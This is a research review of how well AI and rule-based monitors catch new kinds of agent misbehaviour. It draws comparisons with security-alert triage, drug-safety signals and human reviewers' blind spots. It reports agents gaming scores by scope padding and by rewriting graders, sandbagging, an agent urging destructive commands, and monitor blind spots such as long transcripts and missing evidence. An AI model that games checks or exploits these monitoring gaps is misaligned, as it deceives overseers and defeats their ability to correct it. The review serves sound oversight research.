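The most direct test of a prompted monitor comes from Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, who built a clerical task that an agent can cheat on. The agent has to check four customer orders against delivery records and mark each one complete. It sees a score:

score = orders on its list marked complete / all orders on its list.

The agent can raise its score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. A less obvious exploit is *scope padding*, in which the agent adds orders that the task does not require and completes those. An agent that has finished two of the four required orders has a score of 50%. If it adds two others and completes them, its score rises to 4/6, or 67%, although it has done no more of the required work.

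Kezendirane's prompts named the two simple exploits, but none mentioned padding. One prompt defined manipulation as only those two actions. Another defined it as any action that raises the visible score without real progress, and gave the two actions as examples. The monitors included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Two fixed rules that check for the named exploits served as a reference.

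The known exploits came from 60 runs by a Llama agent that nobody had told to cheat. Of those runs, 14 contained an exploit attempt and 35 were honest failures. For padding, Kezendirane scripted 25 runs and compared them with 25 honest failures that had the same number of unfinished orders. Each monitor flagged any run that it scored at 0.5 or higher.

| Monitor and material it read | Known exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | Padding caught (of 25) | Honest comparison runs flagged (of 25) |
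|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, effect-based prompt, action log | 11 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 8B, two-action prompt, action log | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, two-action prompt, log and computed changes | 13 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini missed padding under both prompts. With the effect-based prompt, it flagged 7 of the 25 honest runs but none of the padded ones. A threshold low enough to catch any padded run would therefore have produced at least those 7 false alarms.

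Across all prompts and inputs, 82 of Gemini's 100 explanations mentioned the work on orders outside the task. But Gemini did not conclude that completing extra orders inflates the fraction, even when the prompt included an instruction to judge by effect.

Llama flagged every padded run for a false reason. When it read the action log, all 25 of its explanations claimed that the agent had removed required orders from the list, when the agent had actually added orders. In a working pipeline, the flag would still send the run to a human reviewer, but a reviewer who checked the stated reason would find no orders missing and might close the run as a false alarm.

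Kezendirane did not test a prompt that named padding, so the result does not show how much of Gemini's failure came from the omission and how much from padding being harder to recognise. Padding may also be milder, since it added 17 percentage points to the score, while each named exploit added 50 in Kezendirane's worked example. All 25 padded runs followed one script. Gemini ran at its minimal thinking setting, and a stronger model with more time to reason might do better. A small Llama agent did, however, attempt padding unprompted nine times in a separate set of 288 completed runs.

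### Removing examples from the instructions

*StepShield* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. It tests detectors on 216 trajectories, some of which show agents going beyond their authority, and measures how often each detector intervenes early. One detector is a language model whose prompt contains worked examples from each category of misbehaviour. When the researchers removed the examples of one category at a time, the early-intervention score fell by 0.02 on average.

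This is the best evidence that a prompted monitor can catch a kind of misbehaviour without being given an example of it. But it is a weaker test than removing the category from the instructions, because a prompt without the examples may still describe the behaviour. The categories, which include supply-chain tampering and covert persistence, are also well known in computer security, so the model had probably read about them in training. *StepShield* reports a larger average drop of 0.07 for a detector made of fixed rules. Those rules are not trained, so the drop reflects poor coverage of some categories rather than any effect of withholding examples.

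Adding examples to a monitor's prompt does not necessarily make it better at separating real problems from false alarms. When Yang and colleagues added examples in a follow-up test, misses often fell only if false alarms rose substantially. Kezendirane's small monitor showed a similar tradeoff between prompts. Given the log and computed changes, it caught 4 of the 14 known exploits with the effect-based prompt and flagged no honest failures. With the prompt that named only two actions, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. A team with a fixed review budget gains little from such a change.

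### Training a monitor on known misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues ran the test most similar to the held-out experiments in security. Their benchmark has 3,010 items in three categories: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code; sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the question sways the answer; and specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task. Each misbehaving response has a harmless counterpart that answers the same request.

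Before any training, Qwen3-4B missed 59% of the safety violations in code. After training on that category, it missed none and flagged only 3% of the harmless code. The same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code to 86%. After training on the full dataset, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, which Yang and colleagues describe as unseen in training, compared with 49% for the untrained model. A larger version, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

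These results fit the theory that training on known cases can teach a model to treat other cases as harmless. They also match the web tests, in which Laya failed on path traversal after training only on other attacks. But Yang and colleagues did not hold the false alarm rate fixed, and the model gave only yes-or-no answers. Training on the full dataset lowered false alarms overall, so part of the rise from 49% to 70% may have occurred because the model became more reluctant to flag anything. Training on sycophancy instead produced a model that missed little in almost every category but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses.

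Most of the items are also much shorter than an agent's transcript, since they are mainly answers, reasoning problems and pieces of code.

The source of the training examples may matter as well as their category. Kezendirane cites an experiment in which researchers prompted code-writing models to cheat and trained monitors on the resulting examples. Those monitors often failed to recognise cheating that arose without prompting during a model's training. An operator that writes synthetic examples to fill gaps in its data could have the same problem, even if its list of categories is complete.

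*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes on each of 29 datasets after training them on the other 28. Accuracy varied from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30. Under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before dividing them into training and test parts, the standard deviation was 0.01. An operator who ran only ordinary cross-validation would expect consistent accuracy but might get very different results on a new source of data.

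Two datasets can contain the same kind of misbehaviour, so withholding one dataset does not necessarily withhold a kind of misbehaviour. Only seven of the 29 datasets contained both positive and negative examples. On each of the others, accuracy at a fixed threshold depends only on misses or only on false alarms, so a probe can look much better or worse just by scoring every example slightly higher.

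### Benchmarks that withhold nothing

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking. The figure comes from a study in which Hall and Thompson gave five models MALT, a collection of transcripts where METR's human reviewers had labelled misbehaviour by agents working on its benchmarks. The auditors looked for reward hacking and sandbagging, both of which METR had already defined, so the 98% doesn't measure how well they catch unnamed kinds of misbehaviour.

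Some of the cases were easy for reasons unrelated to their category. For example, every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that graded it and noted in its reasoning that the official scorer would now mark every submission correct. The sandbagging cases were artificial, because researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task and then deleted the instruction from its reasoning. People assigned the labels by reviewing transcripts, so they would probably label misconduct as harmless if the transcript did not reveal it.

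OpenTools also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. With 98% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, about 3% of runs would have to contain reward hacking to produce that ratio. Where misconduct is rarer, false alarms outnumber real catches by much more.

Monitors do worse when they have to find misconduct in a very long transcript. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, all of which contain reward hacking. The median transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is part of a hack. The monitor has to identify the hacking commands by number.

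Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight models tested. On average, it found 73% of the hacking commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it listed were correct. GLM-5.2 did worst, finding 33% of the hacking commands, and 37% of those it listed were correct. These figures are not comparable with the 98%, because a monitor that finds one of a hack's four commands scores 25% here but would still have brought the run to someone's attention. The set also had no honest runs, so the results give no false alarm rate for whole runs.

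Li and colleagues did not withhold any category, and the way they built HackBench limits what it can show about new ones. For 128 of the transcripts, a language model inserted hacks from a list of eight categories, such as fabricating results or training on test data. The other 41 hacks occurred naturally, but GPT-5.6 Sol screened the transcripts for candidates before people checked them, so the benchmark leaves out any natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to recognise. If monitors share blind spots, a benchmark built with one monitor's help will tend to leave out the hacks that other monitors would also miss.

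In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues wrote prompts to detect four named flaws, such as an agent having access to the answers, and refined them on one set of transcripts. They then tested the frozen prompts on 742 other transcripts, including some from three benchmarks not used in development. Although the flaws were the same throughout, performance varied substantially by benchmark, flaw and model. A monitor can therefore miss a familiar problem in a new setting, so when a test changes both the setting and the kind of misbehaviour, it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. Monitoring can also fail in a familiar setting. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that both AI auditors and people with AI assistance failed to identify most of the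 sabotage planted in research transcripts.

### When the transcript lacks the evidence

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) report the worst result, in *BenchShield*. They collected exploits from public runs of three agent benchmarks. They then gave a language model the task description, the agent's transcript and the final result for a sample of 40 hacked and harmless runs from 26 tasks, and asked whether each run contained reward hacking. By majority vote over three trials, the model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the harmless runs. Its average accuracy was 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

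By design, the test included no new kinds of exploit, so novelty does not explain the failure. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to missing evidence. A transcript shows what the agent attempted, but often not whether the attempt reached the grader. When their own system used records from the host computer, including which data the grader received and where the final score came from, it was 96% accurate on the runs where it gave a verdict. It gave none on 18 of 144 runs. Those were different runs from the 40, so the comparison does not show exactly how much the extra records helped, but it does show why AISI's definition includes "other available evidence" as well as actions and outputs.

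In two of their cases, an AI auditor recognised cheating that the system's structural rules could not attribute to the agent. In one, a robot-control program secretly rewrote the physics model so that the robot weighed almost nothing. The auditor received the program, its edit history and a statement of the task's goal. This setup resembles Kezendirane's effect-based prompt, which failed, but the auditor used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, with more reasoning and narrower evidence. Two chosen cases cannot show which of these differences mattered.

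The same study shows how a new kind of warning can turn up among cases that fit no existing class. Annotators sorted the conditions that had made each exploit possible into set classes, and 43% fitted none of them. About a fifth of the notes on these unclassified cases described the same pattern, in which the grader opened the agent's file in a way that let the file run code during grading. Zheng and colleagues could propose this pattern as a new class because people had written down what happened instead of forcing each case into the nearest category.

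### How far the security results carry over

For trained monitors, the security tests are a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size. Yang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as the tests on web requests and network traffic did, and the mechanism, that a model learns only the signs in its training labels, does not depend on the subject. In the security tests, the loss ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything depending on which attack researchers withheld, and nobody has measured the equivalent range for agents at a fixed false alarm rate.

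The good results for zero-shot models are a poorer guide to monitoring agents. Jev escalated nearly every withheld web attack at a 5% budget, but most of those attacks were visible in a single short request, and what counts as an attack is fairly settled. Judging an agent requires knowing what its task was for. Gemini could describe padding accurately and still approve of it. There is no close parallel to this when a web request asks for a server's password file. An agent's transcript can also be thousands of times longer than a web request. Kezendirane cites work in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

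Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges reading one trace at a time miss failures that appear only when someone compares several. The cache notes are an example. Nearly all the held-out tests here score runs one at a time, so they would count such a case as a miss for every monitor, even one whose instructions named the behaviour.

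## Records of filters in use: security teams, an AI laboratory and drug safety

In an experiment, researchers know which items are harmful and can count the ones a filter misses. In a working queue, organisations discover a miss only through something else, such as a user complaint or a later investigation. Records from working queues are therefore weaker evidence of how often filters miss new kinds of harm, but they do show how organisations discover these misses.

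### Four years of alerts at a supercomputing centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. It analyses 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitoring software raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The software raised about 134,700 alerts a day until August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, automatic rules handled 45% of the alerts by blocking the source or taking similar action, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine.

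The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger (a correct detection with a legitimate explanation, such as an approved security test) | 48.9% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |
| Successful attack | 0.01% (1,114 alerts) |

The last row depends on only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of its 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, about one alert in a million would have been tied to a successful attack. The true share could also be higher, because the unknown group may include attacks that the team missed.

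The team's investigation reports describe 11 successful attacks over the four years. Network alerts did not reveal four of them. Users noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the other two. In all four, the attacker was using a legitimate account and did little on the network that looked wrong.

One of the four shows what can happen when a new kind of harm appears. An attacker took over an account and installed programs that mined cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. No network alert fired, because no rule covered mining. The team could write one only because it had learned of the attack from outside the alert system. When someone with an internal account later mined Bitcoin, the new rule raised an alert. It was the only alert about the mining among 24,921 that day, and the team acted on it.

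Another of the 11 attacks exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a previously unknown flaw. The monitoring software still raised 18 alerts, because the attacker then scanned the network and existing rules covered scanning. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports that industry's definition of a zero-day attack differs significantly from the one many studies of machine-learning detectors assume. A detector that catches a zero-day attack in the industry's sense may only have recognised familiar behaviour after the break-in.

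Alerts can also go off without anyone acting on them in time. In the attack that produced 1,101 alerts, the intruder got in through a database account with no password. The same intruder had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier. Each scan raised an alert, but the signals were too weak to attract attention. On the day of the attack, the first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the intruder connected. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11.

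Grouping alerts caused a different kind of loss. To reduce volume, the monitoring software combined many scans from one source into a single alert and left out the list of computers scanned. When Yang, Chen and colleagues recovered the missing targets from raw connection logs, the number of known targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre keeps those logs for only two years, so a team that learned of a new kind of attack after that could not work out which computers the attack had targeted.

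### Whether unusual alerts deserve attention

Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether unusual alerts point to real attacks. They ranked alert types from most to least common and gave rarer types higher scores. Each computer's daily score was the sum of the scores for the different types of alert it triggered that day.

In all three attacks with enough data, the affected computers scored far above most others. Of two other measures, irregularity in the volume of a computer's alerts picked out one of the attacks, and irregularity in their sequence picked out two.

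| Attack | Related alerts | All alerts that day | Unusual by rarity | Unusual by sequence | Unusual by volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open port used to flood other networks | 12 | 17,946 | Yes | No | No |
| Database break-in | 1,101 | 17,839 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 1 | 24,921 | Yes | Yes | No |

This is evidence against a filter that closes alerts because they look unlike the usual ones. But the evidence comes from only three attacks, and the study does not give a false alarm rate for any threshold on the score. The score also cannot find an attack that triggers no alert. And unusual activity often has an innocent cause. The researchers found 384 internal addresses that had triggered scanning alerts for no documented reason. Some belonged to web crawlers, or to legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without telling the security team.

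A second result supports keeping unusual alerts. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, tested DeepCase, which groups similar sequences of alerts for analysts to label. DeepCase gives a new sequence no score if it is too unlike any known group or if the system's confidence is too low. On a public dataset of simulated attacks, it left an average of 8,558 alerts unscored in each test, of which 6,389 (75%) were malicious. A team that closed every unscored alert would have missed these malicious ones.

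Other results on the same public data complicate the case for rarity. *CT0* (2026) combined 1.59 million of the alerts into 47,064 groups and allowed reviewers to examine about a quarter of the groups. A model that ranked groups by alert type and a rough count kept only 6.0% of those containing attacks, compared with about 25% for random choice. Ranking by the number of alerts alone kept 42.4%, presumably because many of the simulated attacks set off a lot of alerts.

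As in Canale's simulation, counting lost alerts can overstate the number of lost attacks. An untuned language model in the same test kept only 5.7% of the attack groups, but these covered 21 of the 48 attack stages, which is still less than half.

Ranking alerts by count would have worked for the database break-in in Illinois, where one computer triggered 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with an average of 0.14. But it would have put the single mining alert near the bottom. A new kind of harm can trigger many alerts or few, so neither count nor rarity is a safe basis for closing them.

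### A filter that copies analysts' decisions

Turcotte and her colleagues built AACT for Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Sophos analysts either place an alert in an investigation or close it as benign. AACT predicts how likely they are to investigate each alert and, if the chance is low, closes it before they see it.

The system relies mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts. It assigns each alert to a category, such as "unfamiliar sign-in properties", and calculates

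investigation rate = alerts in the category that analysts investigated / alerts in the category that analysts resolved.

It does this over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, for the individual customer and across all customers. It calculates similar rates for the users and machines named in the alert, and for how often analysts labelled alerts malicious. Other inputs include the time since the category last appeared. A model made of many small decision trees turns all these inputs into a probability.

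A category that is new to a customer has no resolved alerts, so its investigation rate for that customer would be 0/0. AACT sets the rate to 0, the same value it gives a category whose alerts analysts have always dismissed. This rate influences the model's output more than any other input, and a high rate raises the score. Alerts in a new category therefore start without the signal that would most help them reach an analyst.

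The other inputs can partly make up for this. They include the time since the category last appeared, and if analysts have taken new categories seriously before, the model can learn that pattern. An attack that is new to one customer may also have a history with others, but one that is new everywhere has no local or global rate.

Turcotte and her colleagues mention a more principled option, which is to start each category with an assumed history. For example, analysts investigated about 13.5% of the 1.2 million alerts in the Sophos dataset. If every category started with the equivalent of ten alerts at that rate, a new category would have a rate of 13.5%. One with a thousand dismissals and no investigations would have

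(0 + 1.35) / (1,000 + 10) = 0.13%.

The two categories would then no longer look the same to the model.

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%. Its false-negative rate, the share of alerts deserving investigation that it wrongly closed, was 1.36%. Sophos considered this acceptable, partly because analysts make more mistakes when they have more alerts to read. In all but two cases, other alerts from the same security event reached analysts, so AACT missed fewer events than the rate for single alerts suggests.

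### What the false-negative rate cannot show

To measure the rate, Sophos had analysts review a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed, a more careful method than simply comparing its decisions with past labels. The sample represented each category equally, so common categories did not dominate it. Sophos also excluded automatically closed alerts from later training, which avoids the feedback problem that arises when a team records unexamined items as harmless.

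The sample can still reveal only what analysts recognise. Suppose that AACT receives 10,000 alerts that analysts would investigate and closes 136 of them, a false-negative rate of 1.36%. It also closes 100 alerts from a new kind of attack. If analysts see some of these in the sample and take them for ordinary activity, they label them benign. The 100 alerts then count neither as misses nor as alerts deserving investigation, so the measured rate stays at 1.36%. The true rate is

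(136 + 100) / (10,000 + 100) = 2.3%.

Even if analysts recognised every one, the overall rate would rise by only about one percentage point, although the filter had missed the new kind completely.

The sample's design helps if the new attack has its own category, but analysts may never see an attack that falls into a large existing one. For example, when 100 new attacks are mixed into 100,000 harmless sign-in alerts, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the attacks.

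AACT missed two events entirely, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Someone reported the events afterwards, and Sophos corrected the labels. Turcotte and her colleagues explain that customers usually report such mistakes before the next round of training, but a wrong label can affect the investigation rates immediately. One analyst's mistaken dismissal can therefore lower the scores of similar alerts that no analyst has read. To reduce this risk, Turcotte and her colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions that several analysts have made independently, although several analysts can still miss the same thing.

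### Few studies test a filter in a working queue

Ndichu and colleagues' survey of alert screening does not count how many studies tested filters on attacks absent from the training data, but its other counts suggest there is little evidence. Of the 87 core studies, 65 used public benchmarks and 13 used limited or simulated evidence. Only nine used real alerts from security teams or evaluated a system in operation, and one of those, the measurement in Illinois, did not test a filter.

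The survey found only one study that tested its method in more than one environment, written by Ndichu and some of the survey's other authors. It also found very few well-documented negative results, so failures like the one in *CT0* may be underreported. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that researchers train on earlier data and test on later data, report how performance declines over time, and test on organisations left out of training. The later data may include new kinds of attack, but researchers would need to score those separately.

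### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

AI laboratories have published less about their queues than Sophos has. The most detailed account of routine monitoring comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models. It read whole conversations, including the agents' tool calls and chains of thought, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The remaining traffic came mainly from unusual or local setups. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

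SecurityBrief reports that in five months the system monitored tens of millions of coding trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one. So whether a new kind of warning reaches a reviewer depends mostly on the severity the monitor gives it.

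There is some evidence that the monitor can detect behaviour that would be hard to list in advance. In one case it caught, an automated process asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began writing messages meant to make whoever was asking run destructive commands. But reviewers can't tell from the cases the monitor caught which others it scored too low.

OpenAI also checked the monitor against incidents that employees had reported separately. According to SecurityBrief, the monitor had flagged all of them and had also found others. This is useful evidence because the employees noticed the incidents without using the monitor's output, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there had been 20, for instance, a perfect result would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 86% on incidents of that sort.

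The check is also weak evidence about incidents that employees would not notice. People tend to report an agent that deletes their files or does something they did not ask for, but are much less likely to report notes in a shared cache that later agents follow. If the monitor also scored those runs as harmless, neither list would contain them and the two would still agree perfectly. The comparison also counts flags, and a low-severity flag may not bring the case to a human reviewer quickly, or at all.

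The absence of cases at the highest level may mean that the agents did not scheme, or that they did and the monitor missed it. To tell which, OpenAI would need to test the monitor on cases already known to be severe, including some of a kind that the monitor's instructions did not describe.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. While monitoring its use, OpenAI found kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not caught, and it paused access. Part of the problem was that some controls judged one action at a time, so a sequence of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

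This supports watching real use as well as running prepared tests, but it is weaker evidence about the new monitor. OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI already knew about these failures and had designed the safeguards in response. Noticing warnings is also not enough if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

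### Drug safety: when one report is enough

Medicines regulators also receive far more written reports from doctors, patients and companies about suspected side effects than experts can study closely, so the regulators use statistics to decide which combinations of drug and event to examine first.

A common statistic is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the event / share of other drugs' reports that mention it.

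If 5 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 in 1,000 reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. One widely used rule flags a combination of drug and side effect only if the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports mention the combination, and a statistical test suggests that the excess is not due to chance. The rule therefore cannot flag a new side effect on the first two reports, however alarming they are.

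The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the World Health Organization's global database of such reports, uses a measure that is deliberately cautious about small numbers. If experts would expect *E* reports by chance and the database holds *O*, the measure is

log₂((*O* + 0.5) / (*E* + 0.5)).

Suppose *E* is 0.01 and one report arrives. The raw ratio is 100, but the added halves reduce it to about 3. The centre normally looks for combinations where the lower end of the 95% interval is above zero. Even if *E* is practically zero, it takes three reports to meet that test. These precautions prevent many false alarms from coincidences, but they delay detection until similar reports arrive.

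Besides this excess, the centre's ranking model, vigiRank, gives weight to detailed reports, recent reports, written accounts of the case, and reports from several countries. A few well-described cases can therefore outrank a larger number of poorly described ones. But most of these signs grow stronger as reports accumulate, so an isolated first report remains at a disadvantage.

The European Medicines Agency makes an exception for conditions on its list of designated medical events, which are rare, serious and often caused by medicines. Examples are aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow fails to make enough blood cells, and Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. The agency reviews reports of these conditions whatever the statistics show, so even a single report can get attention.

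The list protects warnings about known harms with new causes. If a drug causes aplastic anaemia for the first time, a single report is enough, because aplastic anaemia is on the list. The list does not help if a drug causes an injury that doctors have never described, and the report is not picked up until similar ones arrive or an expert happens to notice it. A comparable list for AI agents could cover outcomes such as the loss of important data, whatever the agent did to cause them. It would miss the cache notes unless they led to an outcome on the list.

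## Studies of human reviewers: alert fatigue, rare targets and trust in scores

A filter's misses need to be compared with what people would miss without one. People often overlook rare targets, and they learn to dismiss alerts that are usually false. A filter may reduce these errors by shortening the queue, but it can also cause new ones if reviewers trust its scores too much. Most of the evidence comes from radiology, drug prescribing and laboratory search tasks.

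### Rare targets that people know to look for

In a typical laboratory test, people look for a letter T among many Ls and report whether they found one, while the experimenters vary how often a T appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

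Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People might become worse at telling targets from other items, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people demanded rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional searchers did not reliably differ from novices. The 1.8 average is probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

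The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A reviewer who learns the outcome of every alert could become more dismissive in the same way. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks do the opposite and begin to count milder examples as members of the rare category.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read during that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, so half showed cancer, and they missed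 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were visible to a reader who expected cancer. But the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

Serious runs at the hypothetical company are 500 times rarer than cancer was in that clinic. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from players who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. The players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared, not just to how often they found anything. If reviewers do the same, seeing many familiar harms will not keep them alert to a new one.

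Boredom may be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues gave 60 people a long letter search and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed targets that appeared 10% of the time and targets that appeared 50% of the time. A shorter queue might therefore help reviewers even if targets remain rare.

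Other remedies have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering. Adding a second reader helped in one study but not in another. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 helped, a burst of common targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that planting known targets among the real ones reduced misses, but not for a target that they never planted.

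Changing the question had a stronger effect. When experimenters asked people which item most resembled the target, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But with this question people picked an item in every display, and the effect returned when they had to decide whether that item was a target. Reviewers of AI agents would face the same problem if they ranked a batch of runs by suspicion and then had to decide which to escalate.

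All these experiments tested rare targets of a known kind. Even the target that Becker and colleagues never planted was one people had been told to find.

### Targets that nobody told the reader to expect

People can also fail to notice a plainly visible object because they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, distinguish this from missing a rare target, because someone who knows a target might appear will give some attention to finding it.

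In a well-known medical experiment, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those had looked straight at it. In a more realistic test, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in scans, one of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better.

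These targets were unexpected, but they weren't new kinds of harm. Radiologists already know what a breast mass looks like, and a gorilla in a scan is not a sign of disease. The experiments therefore don't test whether a reviewer who notices a new kind of harm would understand that it matters.

People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for. In one laboratory task, people tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they tracked white shapes. A filter fitted to past cases has a similar weakness, so a person who works from the same list of known harms may miss some of the warnings that the filter misses.

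Tools that direct attention can make people more likely to miss things they aren't looking for. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of the nose and sinuses that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. With an ordinary display, 12 of 17 noticed at least one of these. With an overlay that outlined the anatomy, participants steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either. Another study, in which surgeons only watched a video, found no such effect from an overlay, but counting the movements of the instruments reduced the share who noticed a stray swab from 47% to 8%. A monitor that highlights suspicious passages in a transcript could also draw attention away from the rest.

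Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) ran the test most like reading a transcript, in *Don't blink*. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that did not belong there. 75% of the physicians pointed it out when it was a line from a television drama, but only 22% did when it described a normal eye examination unrelated to the scan.

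Some physicians may have noticed the sentence but not written it down, and a normal eye examination is no cause for alarm. Still, the large difference suggests that readers miss out-of-place text more easily when it sounds like the text around it. An agent's notes in a shared cache would probably read like ordinary technical text. Physicians who did notice rarely acted on it, and only one mentioned contacting the radiology department.

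### Alert fatigue in clinics and security teams

Prescribing software warns doctors when, for example, two drugs may interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The rates have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

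Overriding an alert is often the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a review of 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates in a group of primary care practices. The researchers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Override rates alone don't show how many real warnings clinicians miss.

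*Alert fatigue* is the usual explanation for inappropriate overrides of alerts, but the term covers at least two mechanisms. Clinicians may receive more information than they can sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it many times. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared the two using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, which covered about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts.

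Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Their response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The drug alert results are less informative because clinicians accepted under 1% of those alerts, so the rate could hardly fall further.

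Other studies have had different results on both points. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which the response rate to a new alert about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite an influential review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Their own results come from comparing clinicians, who may differ in ways that the records don't show.

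If repetition matters more than workload, a triage filter could help most by removing duplicates. A reviewer who has already dismissed fifty alerts about cache writes that day can mistake a new kind of warning for another duplicate.

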